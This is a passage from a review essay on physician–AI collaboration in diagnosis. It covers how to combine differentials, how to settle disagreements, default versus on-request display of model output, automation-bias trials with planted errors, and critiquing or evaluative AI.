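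The result changes much more if the deceptive findings point both parties toward the same wrong disease. If their wrong answers match 80% of the time in the deceptive cases, an agreed answer is right 90% of the time overall but only 11% of the time in those cases. Agreement therefore loses little value when both parties find the same cases difficult, but a great deal when they also make the same mistake in them. The physician cannot tell from the display that she is looking at such a case, and agreement may even encourage premature closure.

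### Which diagnoses each party misses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of combined answers. The study used 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and trainees solve cases, and 40,762 differentials that physicians had already submitted. About 59% of the physicians were residents. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for every vignette.

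To compare the answers, Zöller and colleagues used software that matched each diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology in which synonyms share one identifier. The software then combined the lists by a weighted vote. A diagnosis that a physician or model ranked in position r received that source's weight divided by r, and the weight depended on how accurate the source was on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases.

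For the 76-year-old man with leg pain, suppose the physician ranks cholesterol embolism first and narrowed leg arteries second, while the model ranks internal bleeding first and cholesterol embolism second. If the physician has a weight of 1 and the model has a weight of 1.5, cholesterol embolism scores 1 + 1.5/2 = 1.75, internal bleeding scores 1.5, and narrowed leg arteries score 0.5. The physician's first choice wins, although the model has more weight, because the model ranked it second. An interface that compared only the two first choices would have shown a disagreement.

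Combining one physician's list with one model's gave better results than either alone. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's answer more than adding another physician did.

The gains were possible because physicians and models each listed correct diagnoses that the other had missed. Depending on the model, the model missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the model had listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

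These figures also show that physicians and the strongest model tend to find the same cases hard. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 66% of cases and a physician in 51%. If their misses were unrelated, at least one of the two lists would contain the correct diagnosis in 83% of cases, but the reported ranges imply about 76%. Physicians apparently listed the correct diagnosis in only about 30% of the cases the model missed, compared with 51% of all cases.

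When both first-choice diagnoses were wrong, two models chose the same one more often than a physician and a model did. So q in the formula is lower for a physician and a model, which makes their agreement better evidence that the diagnosis is correct. A hospital that checks one model's answer with another would get a less independent opinion than it might expect.

Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over routine ones, and the physicians had a low rate of correct first diagnoses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and adding a physician helped the best of them least, so a current model would probably gain less. No physician saw the combined list, so the study shows how much correct information two separate answers contain, but not whether a physician would recognize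 the correct diagnosis when the interface displays it.

*Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, 2025) examines how physicians and models influence each other's diagnoses, using 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians wrote their own differentials, then revised them after seeing the ranked list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models. The revised differentials were more accurate and slightly longer.

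The researchers also gave the residents' differentials to the models. Pooled lists from several residents helped the models include the correct diagnosis and rank it first more often, while a single resident's list sometimes improved one model's performance and sometimes worsened it. Pooled lists may be less likely to steer a model away from the correct diagnosis because they omit it less often. In the data from Zöller and colleagues, an individual physician's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, but the combined list of five physicians omitted it in only 22%.

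Pooling does not restore the model's independence, so a hospital would still need to save the model's own list before sending the pooled one. The study used 35 cases and included only trainees, so it gives little basis for estimating how much pooling would help elsewhere.

### Whether a pair beats its better member

With h = 0.6 and a = 0.8, at least one party is right in 92% of cases. The pair reaches 92% only if someone settles every disagreement correctly. Let s be the share of disagreements settled correctly when exactly one party is right. If the physician keeps every agreed answer, the pair's accuracy is

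ha + s[a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)],

or 0.48 + 0.44s in this example. Always following the model gives 80%. The pair does better only if s is above 0.32/0.44, or 73%. A physician who settles 65% of disagreements correctly has judged them better than a coin would, but the pair's accuracy is only 77%. She improves on her own 60% and still falls short of the model.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues gives a rough empirical estimate of s. When only the physician or only the model was right, physicians settled about 64% of the disagreements correctly. The model was right in roughly 78% of these cases, so physicians would have settled more of them correctly by always following it.

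Reviews of the wider literature describe a similar pattern. In their meta-analysis, Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for assisted clinicians over the model alone, and they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Three studies that measured time showed no overall difference, but the confidence interval ran from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarize this meta-analysis together with another from 2026, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, that also covers diagnosis. They report that assisted clinicians do better on average than unassisted ones on several diagnostic measures, but that the size of the effect varies widely and publication bias is a substantial risk. If journals are more likely to publish studies in which assistance worked, the reported average gain is too high.

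*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 clinical studies of medical AI, including systems other than language models. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two rarely complement each other fully. Teams gained more when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output together than in sequence. This is some evidence against asking for separate answers, although differences in the tasks and systems studied could also explain the pattern.

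The gap between a model's score alone and the score of physicians using it has varied between trials of GPT-4 and similar models. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a management trial of 92 physicians, found that those using GPT-4 scored 0.9 percentage points lower than GPT-4 alone (95% confidence interval for the difference −9.0 to 7.2). In *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, a British replication of the 2024 diagnostic trial, 22 physicians scored 73.7% with a language model and 66.3% with conventional resources, but the model alone scored 21.3 percentage points higher than the assisted physicians.

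The British physicians put only 30% of the case questions directly to the model. On the other questions, they often had no complete model answer to accept or reject. An interface that automatically obtains a separate answer from the model for every case would close that part of the gap, but it would not help a physician who reads the correct answer and rejects it.

Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a more favorable result from a Spanish study, in which combining AI with clinicians' expertise produced the highest accuracy, 94.3%. The AI also had more clinical information in that condition, so the figure does not isolate the clinicians' contribution. But *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, treats cases in which a model outperforms its users as a challenge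 to a basic belief of medical informatics, that people and computers do better together. Such cases may support only a narrower conclusion, that two parties can have more correct answers between them than either has alone, yet the pair can still be less accurate than its better member if it chooses badly when they disagree.

### Settling a disagreement

The physician normally makes the final decision, but a hospital could also bring in a second clinician or adopt the model's answer unless someone finds a reason to reject it. The best arrangement depends heavily on the gap between the two parties. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the model are

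a(1 − h) : h(1 − a).

If a physician is right 60% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that it is the model. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that its system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%. Again assuming independent errors, the odds in favor of the model are about 8.7 to 1 on the hard cases and 4.5 to 1 on the emergency cases.

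*Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* reports an even larger imbalance on image-based cases, with Claude 3.7 having the advantage in 15.4 cases for every one in which physicians did. Whoever settled these disagreements would have to choose the correct answer about 94% of the time to match the model's accuracy.

The same preprint found little agreement between models and physicians (kappa of 0.08 to 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance) and infers that they reason in fundamentally different ways. But a large gap in accuracy can produce a low kappa on its own. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and physicians in 50%, and the model is right in every case the physicians get right. Kappa for whether each was right would be only 0.2, although the physicians could not correct any of the model's errors.

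Zöller and colleagues suggest a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which the hospital asks a second clinician only when the first clinician and the models disagree, or when the first clinician is unsure. This saves effort on cases where the two answers match. Its effect on accuracy depends on how the second clinician's opinion is used. Suppose she is as accurate as the first clinician and diagnoses the case without seeing either answer. If her diagnosis matches one of the two, that diagnosis is used; otherwise, the models' answer is used.

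In the earlier example, only the model is right in 320 of the 504 disagreements. The second clinician overturns its answer only if she repeats the first clinician's mistake, which happens in 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, of these cases, so about 294 right answers are kept. Only the first clinician is right in another 120, and the second confirms 72 of them. Adding the 480 cases in which the model and the first clinician were both right gives 846 correct answers, or 85%, compared with 80% for the model alone. The table applies the same calculation to Microsoft's figures, again with independent errors and q = 0.2.

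| Accuracy of clinician and model | Disagreements in which the model is right | Disagreements in which the clinician is right | Disagreements in which neither is right | Accuracy, always following the model | Accuracy with a second clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 63% | 24% | 13% | 80% | 85% |
| 47% and 80% | 70% | 16% | 14% | 80% | 80% |
| 36% and 83% | 78% | 9% | 13% | 83% | 78% |

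A second clinician helps when the accuracy gap is moderate but lowers accuracy when it is large, because two weaker diagnosticians can outvote a stronger one. Weights like those of Zöller and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less accurate sources less influence. The second clinician would be needed often, since the physician and the model disagree in about half the cases in the top row and two thirds in the bottom row. Two clinicians with similar training may also share more mistakes than the calculation assumes, which would make the vote less accurate.

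Even in the bottom row, where the gap is widest, the clinician's separate answer is a useful signal of how much to trust the model's. The model is right 93% of the time when the clinician agrees with it and 78% when she does not. A hospital could act on the model's answer in both cases but order a confirming test more readily when the two disagree. The figures come from clinicians who worked without the model's help, so the signal would weaken if they learned to guess the model's answer.

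The more probable diagnosis is also not always the one to act on first. Suppose the physician suspects internal bleeding in the 76-year-old and a highly accurate model ranks cholesterol embolism first. Her diagnosis may have only a 9% chance of being right, but bleeding after heparin can kill him quickly, and she can check for it with a scan. She should not have to show that bleeding is the likelier diagnosis before ordering one. If she also felt a tender swelling in his abdomen that she never entered in the record, the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to this patient.

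The display should keep both original lists with their rankings, since the model's second choice may be the physician's first. For each disputed diagnosis, it should give the findings that distinguish it from its rival and the test most likely to separate them, such as an eosinophil count or a scan. Showing the facts the model received would let the physician notice if one is missing. The display should also allow for a third diagnosis, because both parties are wrong in about one in eight of the disagreements in the table.

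The model's overall accuracy could mislead the physician when she and the model disagree. A model that is right in 80% of all cases is right in only 63% of the disagreements in the top row, and the second figure is the relevant one for her decision. Hospitals may struggle to calculate it for their own patients. Bokov and colleagues note from research on human second opinions that it is not always possible to establish objectively which of two opinions was more accurate. To find out, a hospital would need later test results, tissue samples or the course of the illness, which it will have for only some patients.

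Bokov and colleagues also warn against treating consensus as a measure of quality. When several models debate a case, pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. A correct answer could be lost in the same way if an interface kept the physician and the model in discussion until they agreed. Bokov and colleagues suggest tracking which facts, hypotheses, tests and risks are preserved, revised or lost during a discussion. For a physician and a model, this record can start from the two locked lists.

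## Model output shown by default or on request

A side-by-side display of two lists can help only if the physician looks at it. The software can show the model's output in every case, only when the physician asks for it, after a delay, or only in cases that the software flags as needing it. These options differ in who decides that the physician needs help, and therefore in which errors go unchecked.

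### Four display rules

Suppose again that the physician treating the 76-year-old man with leg pain suspects narrowed leg arteries, and that the model ranks cholesterol embolism first.

If the output always appears, the physician sees the model's list of diagnoses beside the record when she opens it. The designer has decided in advance that every case needs help, so she gets it however confident she feels. She may still accept a wrong suggestion. She may also stop reading a panel that rarely adds anything, and then miss her own error even though the correct diagnosis is on the screen.

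With a delay, the software waits a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, before displaying the list. The designer still decides that every case needs help, but the pause gives the physician a chance to form her own view, without requiring her to record it as a clinician-first order does. If she spends the 30 seconds answering a message, she is as unprepared as if the list had appeared immediately, and the same errors go unnoticed.

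With output on request, the physician reads the case and clicks a button if she wants the model's list. One argument for this design is that people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them, whereas someone who asks is presumably willing to listen. But if she feels sure that the problem is in the leg arteries, she won't click, and her error will go uncaught.

Software can also decide case by case whether to show the model's output. The physician enters her diagnosis, the software compares it with the model's, and the output appears only if the disagreement is serious enough. AI Consult, a system that reviews clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics, grades its alerts in a similar way. A high threshold lets moderate errors through, while a low one produces so many alerts that the physician may start dismissing them. At any threshold the designer chooses, the software misses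 errors that the physician and the model both make, because their diagnoses agree.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, measured how often people and an AI make the same mistake in a simpler task. Eighty-six laypeople judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. For about 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants made the same mistake, so no advice appeared and the error went uncorrected. When wrong advice did appear, they kept their own correct answer 84% of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the AI's answer always appeared, a difference that could be due to chance.

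If a physician and the model make different wrong diagnoses, software that looks for disagreement would still display the model's list. That can't happen in this task, where two wrong answers are always the same.

### Requests depend on doubt

Showing model output on request works well only if physicians feel unsure when they are wrong. HealthDay's *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that examined whether they do. The researchers gave 118 US general internists two easier and two harder vignettes, revealing each in stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results. After each stage, the internists listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they also named any further tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials they wanted.

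The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. They asked for fewer additional tests when they were more confident. Meyer and colleagues concluded that physicians may not request additional resources when they most need them.

The study supports the worry about confident errors, but it does not show that requests are useless. The internists responded to difficulty, asking for reference materials more often on the harder cases. They were also taking part in an online exercise, where they listed what they would want from options that did not include a model's answer. Physicians may be more willing to click a button for one than to call a colleague.

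*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found a similarly weak link among internal medicine residents. The residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and put more effort into them. But they wanted extra resources in 68% of those cases, compared with 59% of the cases they got right, and the difference was not significant.

An example with invented numbers shows what this costs. A physician diagnoses 100 cases, gets 70 right on her own, and requests the model's output only when she feels unsure:

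| Invented figures | Confident, does not ask | Unsure, asks |
|---|---|---|
| Initially right | 50 | 20 |
| Initially wrong | 20 | 10 |

Suppose a physician would diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly on her own. She asks for the model's output in 30 cases, which include only 10 of her 30 errors. If she corrects 6 of those errors after seeing the output but changes 2 of her 20 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, she finishes with 74 correct diagnoses.

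Default display would also show her the model's output in the 70 cases where she feels confident and so changes her mind less often. If the output leads her to correct 6 of her 20 errors in these cases and abandon 2 of her 50 right answers, she gets 78 cases right overall. With a weaker model that leads her to correct the same 6 errors but abandon 8 right answers, she gets 72 right, fewer than the 74 she would get with display on request.

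Whether default display helps therefore depends on the correction rate (c) and the misleading rate (m) in the cases she would not have asked about. Here it adds 20c − 50m correct answers, so if c is 30%, default display is better as long as m stays below 12%. This assumes that she treats the output the same way under both rules in the cases where she is unsure. She might not, because default display lets her read the model's list before she has thought about the case.

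### Delay, request and commitment against ordinary display

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several of these rules in one experiment. They recruited 199 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

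In the two ordinary displays, the AI's suggestions and an explanation appeared immediately, and one display also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The other three displays used cognitive forcing, requiring participants to click for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it. Each participant worked under two conditions, one of which could have no AI, and saw three wrong suggestions in each condition with AI.

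| | No AI | Ordinary display | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But even with forcing, participants did much worse on meals that the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. The averages suggest that a gain and a loss nearly canceled out. Compared with ordinary display, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, but lowered it from about 72% to 67% on the rest.

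These figures combine the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, but the experiment was too small to show that they work equally well. Participants gave 663 answers to wrong suggestions across the five displays, or about 130 per display. Kokje and colleagues point out that the combined result does not show that display on request reduced over-reliance. It also does not show that committing first did.

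Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary display, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also reported slightly less trust in the forcing designs and slightly less willingness to use them often, but both differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues argue that a design's effectiveness trades off against how well people like it. Their main evidence is that participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. That correlation could also arise because people who trust a system follow it more, whatever the display.

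Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share in which participants high in the trait got both ingredients right from 2% to 11%. For those low in the trait, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient alone (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The evidence that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy mental effort is therefore weak. The participants high in the trait were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

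Buçinca and colleagues did not study physicians diagnosing patients. Their participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, had no professional knowledge to use, and risked nothing by following a bad suggestion. The researchers expect the results to generalize because experts also use mental shortcuts, but they tested only one task.

In another of their face-matching experiments, Kokje and colleagues tested on-request display by itself, comparing it with automatic display. The 80 lay participants asked for the AI's answer on only 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. When they did not ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but missed more of its correct answers. Overall accuracy was about the same with both types of display.

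People may also request evidence and answers for different reasons. In a further experiment, the AI's answer always appeared, but participants could request a score for how similar the two faces were. Those who requested the score agreed with the AI less often, probably because they had asked out of suspicion. An interface could have separate buttons for the model's diagnosis and its evidence, but designers should not assume that physicians click both for the same reason.

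### Planted errors in the Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues, run from June to August 2025, in which physicians had optional access to a language model that gave some wrong advice. The 44 participants were registered physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

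Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could use conventional resources and consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for the 22 physicians in the control group and planted errors in three of the six for the other 22. Three physicians blinded to group assignment graded the differential, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

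| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Physicians had to decide whether to look at its advice before they knew what it was, so they could not use the option to avoid bad advice. Once they had looked, they had to recognize any error from the text. Even frequent errors can be hard to spot. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants noticed that the classifier had failed. Physicians who ask because they are unsure may also be the least able to reject a wrong answer.

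The planted errors affected only half the cases, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice the average, or about 29 points in top-diagnosis accuracy if they account for the whole gap. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the gap in the altered cases among those who did was about 41 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who noticed an error might also have distrusted correct advice in other cases, which would spread the loss across all six.

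The control group received good advice and no group worked without advice, so the loss does not measure how often wrong advice misled physicians. Some physicians in the error group may have been wrong on their own and missed the help that correct advice would have given them. The loss combines that missed benefit with the harm of abandoning right answers, and the trial cannot separate the two. It also cannot show whether the training helped, since all the physicians had completed it.

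Most importantly, the trial cannot show whether default display would have done worse, because both groups had optional access. Default display would have shown the planted errors to the physicians who never looked at the model's output. The gap on the altered vignettes would have grown from about 29 points to 41 if these physicians had reacted like those who did look, but it would have stayed the same if they had felt sure of their own diagnoses and ignored the advice. Default display would also have given more physicians the correct advice on the other vignettes.

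A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, kept the output optional but added a warning. In the trial, 72 trained physicians worked on six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

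Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which of them helped. The result suggests that software can flag advice for closer examination without hiding any of it. The light would fail when the three models made the same error as ChatGPT, and it would not help a confident physician who never opened the recommendation.

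### When clinicians do not ask

A tool that physicians must choose to use can also fail because they rarely use it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such a tool in the UK's National Health Service. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and its algorithms give separate yes-or-no results for signs of heart failure, an irregular heart rhythm and valve disease. The researchers randomized 205 general practices, 96 to receive the stethoscopes and training and 109 to continue with usual care. Under the trial protocol, clinicians could use the device at their own discretion.

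After 12 months, the practices with stethoscopes had not detected more heart failure (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with more than 700,000 patients. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and did not fit well with the electronic record.

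Patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as patients who were not. Doctors chose whom to examine and probably chose patients with symptoms, so this difference does not show that the device more than doubled detection. But even a real effect of that size would have been hard to detect across all registered patients. If no patient was examined twice, doctors used the device on 1.8% of them. If those patients were at average risk, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the total by only about 2.4%, well within the trial's margin of error. The increase would be larger if doctors chose patients at higher risk.

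Doctors sometimes rarely request support from software when it isn't shown by default. In *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment*, van Wyk, van Wijk and colleagues (2008) randomized 38 Dutch general practices to automatic alerts, support on request or neither. The software applied fixed guideline rules to find patients who needed screening or treatment for abnormal blood fats. Of the patients who needed screening, doctors screened 65% with alerts, 35% with support on request and 25% with neither, though support on request was not clearly better than none.

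Alerts have a clear advantage in that task because a doctor who has forgotten a test needs only a reminder. When the advice requires more judgment, physicians may ignore most of it. *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision* (2008) compared on-request and automatic checks among 28 primary care physicians, using software that looked for prescribing problems such as wrong doses and interactions. Physicians who had to request a check saw 41 of 4,445 problems (0.9%) and revised the prescription for 31 of them. Physicians with automatic alerts, who could set how severe a problem had to be to trigger one, saw 668 of 6,505 (10.3%) and revised the prescription for 81. Automatic alerts led to revisions for a larger share of all problems (1.2% against 0.7%) but produced far more unwanted warnings. Neither approach reduced the overall number of prescribing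 problems.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared automatic and requested software output on breast X-rays. Nine radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice, with software that marked suspicious areas. In one reading the marks appeared automatically, and in the other each mark stayed hidden until the reader queried its location. Readers averaged 0.57 unaided and 0.62 when they queried locations themselves, on a scale where higher values mean better detection. They did not improve with automatic marks.

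A reader who queries a location has already noticed something there and wants help judging it. In diagnosis, the equivalent would be asking the model whether cholesterol embolism fits the case. The answer can help a physician weigh a diagnosis she is considering, but she won't ask about a disease that hasn't occurred to her.

No published trial appears to have randomized physicians to see a language model's output either by default or on request. Goh and colleagues made access optional for the whole chatbot group, and Everett and colleagues varied the display of the synthesis view only when they also varied the order of answers. To show whether default display corrects confident errors or leads physicians away from right answers, a direct comparison would need to include some wrong output. It would also need to record, in some groups, each physician's diagnosis and confidence before any output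 appeared.

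## Models that critique a differential or ask questions

A model that supplies a differential needs only the case, but a model that critiques one also needs the clinician's own differential. The critique lists the findings for and against each of her diagnoses, the findings that none of them explains, and sometimes a diagnosis she left out. A model can also just ask questions, without offering evidence or diagnoses.

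Suppose the physician treating the 76-year-old man with leg pain lists narrowed leg arteries, a pinched spinal nerve and internal bleeding. The same model could respond in any of these ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Rival list | Cholesterol embolism, then internal bleeding, then narrowed leg arteries, each with its evidence |
| Critique | Narrowed arteries and a pinched nerve both fit pain on walking, but neither explains the abnormal kidney results. Bleeding fits the recent heparin, but the list cites no fall in the blood count. Nothing listed accounts for the legs, the kidneys and the timing together. |
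| Question | Which findings does your leading diagnosis leave unexplained? |

The rival list includes the right disease, so the physician only has to recognize it. The critique identifies what her own list fails to explain, but she must think of the disease herself. With the question, she must also work out what her list fails to explain.

These forms overlap. A critique that ends with "consider cholesterol embolism" also supplies a diagnosis, and a question that mentions the kidneys conveys most of what the critique would. The synthesis view in the Everett trial combined a critique with the model's own list of diagnoses, so the trial provides little evidence about critique alone.

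### From critiquing programs to evaluative AI

Critiquing programs are much older than language models. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller built ATTENDING, which took an anesthesiologist's plan for a patient and returned a written discussion of its risks and the alternatives. Langlotz and Shortliffe (1983), in *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans*, reworked ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer drug treatment. Physicians using the original version had to override its recommendation whenever they preferred a slightly different plan. In the new version, they entered their own plan and the program commented on important differences. Both programs critiqued plans for treating or managing a patient, not diagnoses. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a similar division of labor called "evaluative AI", in which the software gives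 evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering, without necessarily recommending one.

Tim Miller illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then defends that decision. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never offers an answer. When he described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

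People may choose differently when they have work to finish. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations. Participants in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also rated the designs that made them think first as more complex.

The argument for Prudence starts from how people diagnose. A physician notices something that needs explaining, forms a few hypotheses and looks for findings that support or undermine each. If software recommends a diagnosis, she must also work out why it gave that answer and whether to trust it, whereas evidence about her own hypotheses lets her stay focused on the diagnosis. Tim Miller also defends the quick intuitions that experts usually start with, and wants software to build on them. He cites a study of gastroenterology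 cases in which intuition outperformed step-by-step testing of hypotheses. He recommends the approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time for exploring options, but a busy physician may not have that time.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, based a version of evaluative AI on a quantity called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a finding e gives to a hypothesis h is

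w = log₂ [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

A finding has a positive weight if it is more common when the hypothesis h is true than when it is false, and a negative weight if it is less common. If the findings are independent both when h is true and when it is false, their weights add to the logarithm of the initial odds.

This example uses invented numbers for the 76-year-old. The physician is 80% sure of narrowed leg arteries, which is odds of 4 to 1, or +2 on this scale. If 5% of patients with that diagnosis have a fever, compared with 20% of similar patients whose pain has another cause, the fever has a weight of −2. If kidney results are abnormal in 10% and 40% of the same two groups, the abnormal results also have a weight of −2. The total is −2, or odds of 1 to 4, so the probability of narrowed arteries has fallen from 80% to 20% without any mention of another disease.

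The software still has to consider other diseases internally. P(e | not h) is an average over everything else the patient might have, so a program that overlooks cholesterol embolism will underestimate how often the alternatives damage the kidneys, and therefore understate the evidence against narrowed arteries. Critiquing a diagnosis well therefore requires much of the knowledge needed to make one.

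In behavioral experiments, Le and colleagues found that people who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied on the software less than people who received recommendations. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often. This is understandable, since withholding a recommendation prevents people from copying wrong advice but also makes correct advice harder to use.

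A language model writes its evidence as prose, which is not guaranteed to reflect a calculation like the one above. In the position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for basing such systems on computational argumentation, a family of formal methods in which claims support or attack one another and a program works out which ones to accept. They envisage several models, built from different sources and styles of reasoning, deliberating over the same hypotheses.

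### A nephrology trial with supplied suggestions

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in kidney medicine in which the feedback was a supplied answer rather than a critique. The paper calls the intervention a feedback workflow, and the trial's name, REFINe, which stands for "Reasoning Enhancement With Feedback From a Generative AI in Nephrology", also suggests a test of critique.

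According to the trial's registry entry, University Hospital, Lille's *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial (REFINe)*, participants in the AI group read a written case, entered up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence. The software then displayed GPT-5's own diagnostic suggestions, and participants could revise their answer once before it locked. The trial allowed no additional information, prompts or coaching. The control group entered up to three diagnoses and moved on.

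Bentegeac and colleagues describe the suggestions as frozen, so GPT-5 presumably produced them in advance from the case alone. If so, a participant's list could not influence them, as in the first pass of a two-pass design. But the software did not compare the two lists or comment on the participant's reasoning.

The trial included 97 participants, three quarters of them nephrologists and most of them in France, who completed 556 case evaluations.

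| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 53 |
| Top-3 accuracy, first answer | 37.2% | 25.4% |
| Top-3 accuracy, final answer | 37.2% | 57.5% |
| Top-1 accuracy, final answer | 33.0% | 51.5% |
| Median confidence in final answer, out of 10 | 6 | 7 |

The AI group's top-3 accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than the control group's, and its adjusted odds of a correct answer were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.2). Completion times did not differ significantly. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

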